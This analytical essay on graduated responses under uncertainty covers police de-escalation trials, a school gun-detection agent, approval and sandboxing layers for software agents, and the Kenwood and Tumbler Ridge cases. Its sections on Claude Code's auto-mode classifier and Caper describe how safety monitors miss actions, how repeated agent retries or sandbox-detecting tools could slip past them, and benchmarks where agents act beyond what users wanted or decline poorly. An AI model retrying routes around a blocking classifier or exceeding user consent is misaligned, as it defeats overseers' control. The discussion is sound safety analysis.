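Counting how often officers use force can miss an improvement, as a trial in Tempe, Arizona, shows. In early 2020 the city trained a randomly chosen half of its patrol officers with a course it had developed. Trained officers used force about as often as the others. But Orosco, White and Watts (2025) report in *Can De-escalation Training Reduce Use of Force and Injuries to Citizens* that the trained officers used fewer strikes and spent more time at the scene when they did use force. They were also less likely to injure people, and Engel and Cherkauskas put the reduction at 58 percent. The trained officers seem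 to have shifted to milder kinds of force.

*Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Virginia Beach that checked whether officers were using what they had learned, which few earlier studies had done. The researchers watched hundreds of hours of body-camera video and found that trained officers communicated better with the public, but use of force did not fall. Nix, a member of the team, suggests in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that force is rare and depends on much besides communication, including the threat and the kind of calls officers answer.

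A change in something so rare is also hard to detect in a small trial. The Virginia Beach study covered 294 officers. At Chicago's rate, a group of 150 officers would use force about 69 times a year, so a 20 percent reduction would mean about 14 fewer incidents. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. The null result therefore does little to show that the training had no effect, though it is good evidence that better communication doesn't guarantee a large drop in force.

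In Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Tucson, Arizona, 451 officers took part in a trial of a training course called Tact, Tactics, and Trust. The course lasted 13 to 27 hours and relied heavily on video exercises. It made officers give more priority to treating people fairly, but had no detectable effect on how much force they used.

In Cincinnati, 893 officers took a course adapted from ICAT in three four-hour blocks, and neither force nor injuries changed significantly. This result is harder to dismiss because the course included the practice scenarios that Indianapolis had dropped. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that spreading the blocks over a long period may have weakened the effect. That is possible, but Chicago also left weeks between sessions. With so few studies, nobody can tell which part of a course makes the difference.

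Critics of de-escalation worry that slower responses will get officers hurt. Five of the eight studies measured officer injuries, and none found a significant increase. Serious injuries are rare, though, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

### Who did the evaluating

Engel led three of the eight studies in the review, those in Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati, and Cherkauskas worked on the last two. Both randomized trials that favor ICAT therefore come from teams with the same leader. This doesn't make them wrong, and the review also includes the team's own null result in Cincinnati, but replication by independent researchers would be more reassuring. The one ICAT study by an outsider, in Camden, had mixed results. The Chicago team wrote the course it tested, and nobody outside that team has repeated the trial.

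Health care has used de-escalation training for longer than policing has. *Does de-escalation training work?* (Engel et al., 2020) reviewed 64 evaluations, mostly from nursing and psychiatry and none from policing. It found slight to moderate improvements and few harmful effects, but considered nearly all of the study designs questionable. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Effective Is Police De-Escalation Training?* says that communication and empathy are known to calm people, but that it is hard to turn this knowledge into training that works in the field.

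Together, the studies make it likely that some training can reduce force or injuries in some departments, but they don't support a general figure that a designer could enter in a loss table.

### What carries over to machines

Many police officers use force partly to protect themselves. The camera agent has no body, so it can keep watching a person without risk to itself and has one less reason to act early. Everyone else at the entrance may still be in danger, so the time limits for waiting still apply.

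The agent doesn't need breathing exercises either, but it can settle on a first impression. The camera view and the search for other explanations are fairly easy to adapt. Before the agent recommends a severe action, the designer could require it to:

1. describe what is visible without naming the object or the person's intentions;
2. list at least two other explanations, including one that is more serious if there is one;
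3. identify what each explanation fails to account for;
4. look for the observation that would best distinguish between them.

The police trials did not test this exercise on software, and the laboratory effects on officers were small. A language model can also invent an innocent explanation for almost anything. A list of explanations is not evidence, so the agent should change its probability estimate only if listing them reveals something it had overlooked or leads it to a new observation.

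The parts of de-escalation that depend on a relationship are harder to transfer. An officer can introduce herself, listen to an answer and change her mind, but a pupil can't tell a camera that the object is an umbrella unless the school provides a way to reply. The intercom in the decision tree provides one, but the example assumes a member of staff is speaking. These trials offer no evidence that a synthetic voice would calm anyone, and a frightened person might find it worse than silence.

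ICAT training covers people without firearms, while the school's agent looks for guns, so the Louisville and Indianapolis results provide little evidence of how a gunman would react to a quiet lock. They are more relevant to the far more common case in which the object is harmless and the danger comes from the response.

The agent can also influence the people it alerts. In one of the Chicago exercises, officers listened to a radio call and discussed what they might find before they arrived. A message that reads "gun at the entrance" gives staff a single explanation and a reason to panic. At a probability of 0.94 percent, it would be more accurate to send the image with the words "probably harmless, please check from a distance". The same applies to a police call, where the message should include anything that points away from a gun. (A person who knows that the agent responds mildly at first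 could take advantage of it, which is a matter for testing.)

Unlike officers' training, a rule written into software doesn't fade after four months. But the staff who answer the agent's alerts may still need refreshers, and a model update can change the agent's behavior overnight. After each update, the school should repeat the same staged tests with umbrellas, phones and replica guns, and compare the agent's results with and without the search for other explanations. If false alarms fall but the agent misses more of the replicas, the search may only have made it less likely to raise any alarm. The search is worth keeping if it makes the agent better at telling the replicas from the umbrellas, just as the Chicago officers seem to have become better at telling the intruder from the homeowner.

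## Choosing between running, checking, asking and refusing in software agents

Most AI agents work with files, messages and payments rather than cameras, and they often have to judge whether their own next action is right. The threat is then a mistaken action, such as a transfer to the wrong account, and *p* is the probability that the action is a mistake. A stronger response means more scrutiny. The agent can run the action at once, check it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user what they meant, seek approval or refuse. A false alarm wastes time or leaves a useful task undone, while a miss means the agent carries out the mistaken action.

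In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose using an agent's confidence to choose between responses such as proceeding, retrying, escalating and stopping, but they haven't tested the idea. Zhang and colleagues published a control layer called CASEL in October 2026, with a formula for making this choice and a simulation.

### How CASEL chooses

CASEL handles each action that an agent proposes as follows:

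1. Convert the raw score into a calibrated probability that the action is a mistake.
2. Estimate the consequence of a mistake on a scale from 0 to 1, by multiplying a fixed severity for the tool by a factor for scale, such as the amount of money.
3. If the user's intention is too unclear, ask. If the evidence is out of date and the agent can refresh it, do that first.
4. Rule out the modes that the action's reversibility doesn't permit.
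5. Choose the remaining mode with the lowest cost.

Under step 4, the agent may use a sandbox only for changes it can reverse or tools that offer a trial run. It may seek approval only for actions it can't simply undo.

The cost of a mode is the harm it leaves plus the price of using it:

cost = share of mistakes left × *p* × consequence + 0.02 × computing + 0.015 × interruption

The simulation uses these values:

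| Mode | Share of mistakes left | Computing | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run directly | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Verify | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sandbox | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Seek approval | 0.04 | 2.2 | 0.65 |

(Zhang and colleagues list only three interruption costs for the four modes. The table assumes that running and verifying interrupt nobody.)

Suppose an agent is about to make a bank transfer that has a 20 percent chance of being a mistake and a consequence score of 0.8. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

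| Mode | Harm left | Price of the mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run directly | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Verify | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| Sandbox (not permitted) | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Seek approval | 0.006 | 0.054 | 0.060 |

CASEL doesn't permit a sandbox for an irreversible transfer, so the agent should seek approval, even though a sandbox would have the lowest cost. With the same 20 percent chance of a mistake, the agent would directly run a search with a consequence of 0.05 and use a sandbox to try a reversible file edit with a consequence of 0.4.

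The formula is equivalent to a loss table. Verifying the transfer increases the loss by 0.02 if the transfer was right and reduces it by 0.444 if it was wrong, so verifying lowers the expected loss when the probability of a wrong transfer is above 0.02/0.464, or 4.3 percent. The threshold for seeking approval is 11 percent.

CASEL includes refusing among its modes, but the simulation never uses it and doesn't define a loss for it. A designer who wants to include it has to estimate the loss from leaving a correct transfer unsent. If that loss is 0.3, refusing becomes better than seeking approval when the probability of a mistake exceeds 74 percent.

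### What the simulation found

Zhang and colleagues simulated 20 sets of 6,000 task runs, with 20 actions in each run. In the table, a serious mistake is one with a consequence of at least 0.45. Every rule except the first used the same amount of computing.

| Rule | Runs with a serious mistake | Runs with no mistake | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 32.76% | 29.5% | 0% |
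| Rank by probability | 14.75% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.38% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 5.82% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verifying only | 15.53% | 46.6% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget | 11.82% | 45.8% | 4.3% |

CASEL roughly halved serious mistakes compared with ranking by probability. A simpler rule, which ranks actions by probability times consequence and gives the highest-ranked ones the strongest permitted safeguard, did slightly better. But CASEL needed about 30 percent fewer approvals than the simpler rule. An organization with plenty of attentive reviewers might reasonably prefer the simpler rule.

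The version of CASEL that could only verify did worse than ranking by probability. Zhang and colleagues describe it as CASEL without reversibility-aware routing, and they credit that routing with most of the gain. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the version also had neither the sandbox nor approval, so the benefit of matching safeguards to reversibility can't be separated from the benefit of having stronger safeguards.

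Adding a risk budget made things worse. The budget adds up the expected harm of the actions the agent has run directly and, once the total reaches a limit, requires a safeguard for every further action. Late in a run, it therefore uses computation on low-risk actions, which leaves less for the dangerous ones.

Asking helped when the request was unclear. In a separate test, the agent didn't know some part of the user's intention for 10 percent of actions, so even a correctly executed action could be wrong. Asking the user about these cases cut the share of runs with a serious mistake from 19.1 to 8.4 percent. Verifying couldn't help, because an agent that doesn't know which folder the user meant can't check that it deleted the right one.

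These results depend on the share of mistakes each safeguard is assumed to leave. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every safeguard, CASEL's rate of runs with a serious mistake rose to 21.0 percent. Ranking by probability still did worse, at 24.3 percent, so the order of the two rules is more trustworthy than the rates.

A designer can also require statistical proof that the actions an agent runs directly do little harm on average, but the proof takes a lot of data. With 40,000 labeled cases, the test couldn't certify any limit below 0.014, although the true average harm at that limit was only 0.0035.

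### Trying a command before approving it

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command from a coding agent can have different effects in different projects. A standard cleanup command may delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code in another. The instructions for what to delete are stored in a separate file, so an approver that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

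The Caper system saves a copy of the agent's working environment and runs the agent's command with the network switched off. It then gives a second AI model a short report of the files changed, passwords read and connections attempted. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why, so that it can try something safer.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with existing approvers on 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm. Without an approver, 19.7 percent of the tasks ended in harm. That fell to between 14.8 and 18.8 percent with approvers that judged from text, and to 6.7 percent with Caper.

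They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command. Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 71.6 to 7.8 percent and blocked 1 percent of the safe twins. Without the report, the same approver allowed harm in 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins.

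These results can be compared with CASEL's assumptions only roughly, because benchmark tasks are much more dangerous than ordinary work. On the 682 tasks, the approvers that judged from text left 75 to 95 percent of the harm, far more than the 42 percent that CASEL assumes for verifying. Caper left 34 percent on the same 682 tasks and 11 percent on the tasks with hidden harm, so the 15 percent that CASEL assumes for a sandbox is plausible but perhaps optimistic.

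Another system ran each command, showed the agent what had changed, and left it to undo any damage. Even so, 35.3 percent of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, partly because the agent often didn't undo anything. On the 682 tasks, the system did no better than having no approver. Wu and colleagues also note that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

Like CASEL's sandbox, Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy, so it can't try out a real payment. A malicious tool could also detect the sandbox and act harmlessly until it runs outside, and the benchmarks contained no such tool.

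### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before most actions that could change something. In its auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides instead whether an action can run. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project skip the classifier because they do little harm or are easy to reverse. The first version of the classifier checked all other actions with a fast stage that leaned towards blocking, then used a slower stage to reconsider whatever the first had flagged.

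Anthropic has published several error rates, which come from different tests and different versions:

| Test | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | March 2026 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | March 2026 | 17% missed |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | August 2026 | 11% missed |
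| Artificial attacks designed to get past the classifier | August 2026 | 7% missed |

The March figures are from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the August figures are from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which gives no false-alarm rate. The 17 percent figure is based on so few cases that the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

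As at the school, most blocks may still be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones. The false blocks are tolerable because a block is a mild response. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *permission modes*, an approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it, but the classifier can lose it if the software shortens a long conversation, so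 users who need certainty have to write a separate blocking rule.

An outside test produced much worse results. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, reports that researchers ran 128 scenarios and judged 253 actions. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8 percent of the acceptable ones. The requests were deliberately vague about what the agent should change. Some actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70 percent of the unauthorized ones that did. The test used an older model, but vague requests are common enough that a designer shouldn't rely on the 11 percent figure alone.

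People did even worse in Anthropic's study, where only 13.6 percent of testers refused a clearly dangerous command placed among routine permission requests. The testers knew they were in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. CASEL, however, assumes that approval removes 96 percent of mistakes. If approval removed only 13.6 percent, seeking it for the bank transfer would have a total cost of 0.192, compared with 0.160 for not checking.

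### After repeated blocks

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. In a long session, false alarms alone can reach the limit of 20. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, this takes about 5,000 harmless actions.

The limit exists because an agent that keeps trying different routes may eventually find one that the classifier misses. If an agent tried three dangerous routes and each independently had a 17 percent chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43 percent of the time.

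In unattended runs there may be nobody to ask. The March version ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. A few false alarms therefore don't end a long job, but the agent also gets more attempts, so stopping seems better where a single miss would do serious harm. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

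### Whether agents hold back when they should

An agent that recognized its own doubtful cases would need less outside checking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents can do this. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail. The agent should complete one and should refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which might contain conflicting evidence or lack a necessary tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

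The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. On average, models correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1 percent of those they should not. Newer models have since appeared, so the scores may be out of date.

The models declined unsuitable tasks at about the same rate whether the tasks involved changes (63 percent) or only requests for information (62 percent). A graduated response policy would treat these two kinds of task differently, but a designer can't rely on the model to make that distinction.

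Noticing the problem wasn't enough either. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74 percent of the failures happened after the agent had received it from a tool. Some agents also stopped too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent should therefore check the conditions for every step before it takes the first irreversible one.

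Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 bug reports that needed no change to the code. The agents tended to change it anyway. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped somewhat, but they then also held back when a bug was only partly fixed. The instruction seems to have partly replaced unnecessary changes with missed fixes.

The problem persists in newer models. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of judgment in software work, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, although the software already had that feature. The model should have pointed this out and asked what the user needed.

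Asking helps only if the question is good. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On tasks where the user asked for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. No other model asked in more than 5 percent. Of the models' 609 questions, 24 percent were about something the user had left out and 53 percent were about something the user had already said. Across runs of the same task, four models did better when they asked and five did worse.

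A designer should therefore measure how often a question changes what the agent does, as with any other check. The product's settings also affect when the agent should ask. For example, Claude Code's auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user has explicitly asked for them.

### Developers' guidance and suspected wrongdoing

Developers also publish guidance for the models themselves. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the moment before a potentially destructive action is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. On long tasks, where waiting takes a lot of time, it favors choices that people can easily reverse. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise say that a model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption, and should ask if it is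 unsure whether a side effect is acceptable.

Both documents also cover agents that suspect a person of wrongdoing. Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns, propose alternatives or decline to help, and for now it wants Claude to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorization. It argues that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society hasn't set up ways to handle such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model must not take it upon itself to enforce the law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

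Base rates are much of the reason for this preference. Suppose an agent handles the accounts of 100,000 companies, of which 100 are committing fraud. If it recognizes every fraud but also suspects 1 percent of the honest companies, it will suspect 1,099 companies, of which about 9 percent are guilty. A 9 percent chance of fraud is enough to justify asking about a strange payment, but not accusing the company to the police. Someone could also plant false evidence to make an agent report an innocent person, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

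The argument against this rule is that declining to help may not stop real wrongdoing. A fraudster can carry on without the agent's help, and raising the concern may give them time to destroy the evidence. Human accountants sometimes have a duty to report what they find. The rule also applies when the agent is almost certain, so like the school's 90 percent minimum, it accepts some preventable harm to protect people from false accusations. That seems right while nobody can show that agents' suspicions are well calibrated, but the argument for the rule weakens if calibration improves.

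Declining can also harm the user. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. In its constitution, Anthropic therefore prefers that Claude raise concerns before starting a task.

An organization can give its agent an authorized channel for raising concerns, such as a compliance officer. This adds an option between declining and reporting to outsiders, and Anthropic's constitution permits Claude to use such a channel. Similarly, the school's camera agent can call armed police because the school authorized this in advance and set the conditions. An office assistant that comes across a photograph of a gun in someone's email has no such authority, however confident it is about what the photograph shows.

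## Handing the decision to people and calling it off

An authorized channel helps only if the person receiving the message can tell what evidence the agent has and what it is requesting. The camera agent hands over a decision whenever it sends an image to a reviewer, alerts staff or calls the police. Even a good decision can go wrong if the message is incomplete or a correction doesn't arrive, as happened at a Maryland high school in 2025.

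### What the message has to contain

Suppose a reviewer has confirmed the detector's flag. The probability of a gun is now 31 percent, and the agent has locked the doors. It can't call armed police below 90 percent, so it asks the school's security manager to decide. The message could look like this:

| Part | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The original image, the video around it and a live view of the entrance |
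| Probability | 31 percent, or about 3 in 10 |
| Other explanations | An umbrella handle or a replica; no camera has shown the object from a second angle |
| Action so far | The agent locked the doors at 8:41; nobody has called the police |
| Decision needed | Call armed police, keep the doors locked or reopen them |
| Deadline | 30 seconds |
| If nobody answers | The doors stay locked, and the agent asks someone who can see the entrance |
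| Status | Active; the manager can cancel it |

The agent should give the corrected probability, because a raw score of 90 percent could frighten the manager into calling the police when the object is only an umbrella. It should also list what it has already done, or two people may each assume that the other has called the police.

The "decision needed" line also shows recipients whether they have to decide something or only need to know that there is an alert. If the message doesn't make this clear, someone who only needs to know may act.

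### The alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four students were outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice, eating chips. Omnilert's software, which searches the school's camera images for guns, flagged something in one student's hand. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
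|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

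The police therefore arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. They allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no weapon. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the students also allege that an officer thanked them for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem".

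No court has ruled on these claims, but Maryland's inspector general for education had already investigated in November 2025, and the order of events doesn't seem to be in dispute.

The accounts differ more in how they explain the principal's message. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, published by the students' lawyers, alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether the alert was still active. The inspector general's account, as The Baltimore Banner reports it, is more favorable to the principal, who had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the student's hand in the video. Zooming in like this on a phone could make a user overlook the later text canceling the alert. The principal also tried to reach the district's safety staff, and noticed the cancellation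 only after the police said they had cleared the grounds.

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to The Baltimore Sun (2025). A spokesperson said the image had closely resembled a gun. The student thought it looked like a bag of chips when an officer showed it to him. After the lawsuit, Omnilert said it was reviewing the claims and was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). The school district said in 2025 that the inspector general's report affirmed the district's account. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators, but it won't comment on the lawsuit.

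The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part and asks whether the principal would have reported white students. A finding about the software can't settle that question, because the people who handled the alert could see who was in the picture.

### Where each safeguard failed

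| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Omnilert's software | It flagged a harmless object, allegedly with 90 percent confidence |
| Omnilert's reviewers | They forwarded the alert |
| The district's safety staff | They canceled it within about two minutes |
| The cancellation message | The principal didn't notice it in time |
| The rule on who contacts the police | The principal, who received alerts only for awareness, went to the resource officer |
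| The resource officer and the precinct | They passed the report on as a live threat |
| The responding officers | They had not seen the cancellation |

Any such system will produce failures like the first two, and the third safeguard caught them, as it was meant to. A human with the right training looked at the image and made the right decision, which is what people usually want from a human in the loop. The decision had no effect because another route to the police bypassed the people who had made it.

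The principal's screenshot showed the same scene that three officials had just judged harmless, so it should not have changed the estimated probability of a gun. But the precinct received it as a new report of "a suspicious person with a weapon," with no indication that the source was a computer or that anyone had doubts, so an officer hearing it would reasonably expect a gun.

The number of recipients also matters. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of missing a cancellation and raising the alarm anyway, at least one would do so after about 14 percent of canceled alerts. The inspector general advised the district to review how many people receive alerts. Reducing that number would lower this risk at almost no cost.

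Training was a weak point too. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records, so the inspector general couldn't confirm this. Training alone would not have been enough in any case, because a person looking at what seems to be a gun is likely to forget a meeting from two years earlier.

### Making a cancellation reach everyone

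The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The students' lawyers want the dispatch system to log cancellations automatically. They also want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and to tell those officers when a call began with an AI alert. I would combine these ideas for the camera agent as follows:

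1. Keep one record for each incident, and send people a link to it instead of a copy of the image.
2. Display the current status on top of the image at every zoom level, with the time and a reminder to check it. A screenshot will then at least show its age.
3. Log everyone who receives the alert, and ask anyone who forwards it to add the new recipient.
4. Send the cancellation through every channel that carried the alert, including police dispatch.
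5. Ask each recipient to acknowledge it, and phone those who don't.

Nobody seems to have tested this list, but each item addresses something that went wrong at Kenwood. The last two matter most when officers are already on their way. They also affect the thresholds, because the school can justify a strong action on weak evidence only if it can reliably call the action off.

The students' lawyers would also require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible when the only evidence is the picture the reviewers have already rejected. But reviewers make mistakes, and waiting for them to agree would be dangerous if a teacher had since seen a gun in the corridor. A better rule is that new evidence can restart a response but the canceled alert alone can't, and that anyone who sees a gun in person should call the police directly.

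In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville. Matthews reports that an injured student has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* describes another false alarm less than three weeks after the one at Kenwood, when an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found nothing.

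### A warning that OpenAI did not pass on

At Kenwood, a harmless case reached the police after reviewers had dismissed it, while in Canada reviewers decided not to refer a real danger.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at a secondary school before killing herself. She also injured 27 people, according to 정 (2026) in a Korean column on AI and the law.

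At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the ban and wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account (O'Leary, 2026). Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that OpenAI also argued that over-enforcement can distress young people. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the shooting, and in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not doing so earlier.

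Who made the decision is disputed. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to alert the police. Victims and their families have sued, alleging that managers overruled the safety team. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. Nobody has yet proved how specific the chats were, or that a report would have prevented the attack.

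### Judging the decision without hindsight

Anyone who knows about the attack will find the warning hard to excuse. To judge it fairly, we would need to know what the chats contained and how many similar accounts OpenAI banned whose owners never hurt anyone. OpenAI has made neither public. British Columbia's attorney general says the company refused to share the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

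The second fact, the share of such accounts that belong to future killers, matters as much as the first. If it were one in 10,000, reporting them all would send the police to 9,999 people who would have hurt nobody for every killer. If it were one in 50, a quiet police inquiry into each would be easy to defend.

If the report about the employees is right, their view is better evidence against the decision than the attack itself, because they formed it without knowing what would happen. It would still help to know how often staff had wanted to report an account and no attack followed.

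The old standard also had a fault that someone could have spotted in June 2025. Requiring an *imminent* risk means waiting for more evidence, which makes sense only if somebody keeps watching. When OpenAI banned the account, it stopped seeing what the user wrote there. Its system for catching banned users missed her second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

A ban is also a weak response to a real threat, because it removes access to a chatbot but does nothing about the person, the plan or any weapons. Calling the police is a severe response, and OpenAI seems to have had little in between for a case like this one. This is the single-threshold problem again, except that the weaker response is a ban instead of logging.

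### What changed in 2026

O'Leary's letter describes broader criteria, under which a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account under the new criteria, but that doesn't show whether the reviewers misapplied the old ones.

The company also added intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a more detailed investigation of serious cases before any referral, and a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact who may receive notifications. Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July it would notify parents when a teenager with a linked account breaks its rules on violence. A parent can ask questions that a company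 can't, but this helps only families with linked accounts.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't disclose how many referrals led to charges. The total could mean that OpenAI is stopping attacks, or that it is reporting many people who pose no danger. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing these numbers.

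One of the cases it cites as a success shows why the contents of a handover matter. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies the charge and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked information they needed, because the replies might have made his words look more innocent or more alarming.

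Canada's government asked OpenAI to recheck the messages it had flagged over the previous year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Publishing the result would show how many more people OpenAI would have referred to the police under the new criteria. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for this kind of openness instead of more referrals. I think both may be needed, but openness should come first, since nobody can set a sensible threshold for referrals without knowing what referrals lead to.

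정 also warns that a company that looks for dangerous users may end up with more legal responsibility than one that never looks, which gives companies a reason to stop looking. The column recommends deciding in advance who may escalate a case and on what grounds, and keeping the reasons for each decision in a record that nobody can alter later. An auditor could also use that record to judge a decision by what the reviewers knew at the time.

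### Reviewers who agree too easily, or stop looking

People checked the machine's flag in both cases, and a policy that relies on human approval is only as reliable as that check. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, only 13.6 percent of people refused a clearly dangerous command, which suggests how weak the check can become when someone approves one harmless request after another.

Experts also defer to machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists graded 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82 and 46 percent correctly.

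Reviewers develop the opposite habit, dismissing alerts, when nearly every alert is false. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of warnings about prescriptions. Many of those overrides were probably justified, but a reviewer used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

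People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Guns are about as rare for the school's reviewers, at roughly one in 106 flagged objects.

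If reviewers also missed 30 percent of guns instead of 5 percent, a "no gun" answer would leave the probability at 0.29 percent instead of 0.05 percent. That is above the 0.12 percent threshold for alerting staff, so the agent should alert them whatever the reviewer answers. The review would still help the agent decide whether to lock the doors, because a confirmation would raise the probability to 25 percent, which is enough to lock them.

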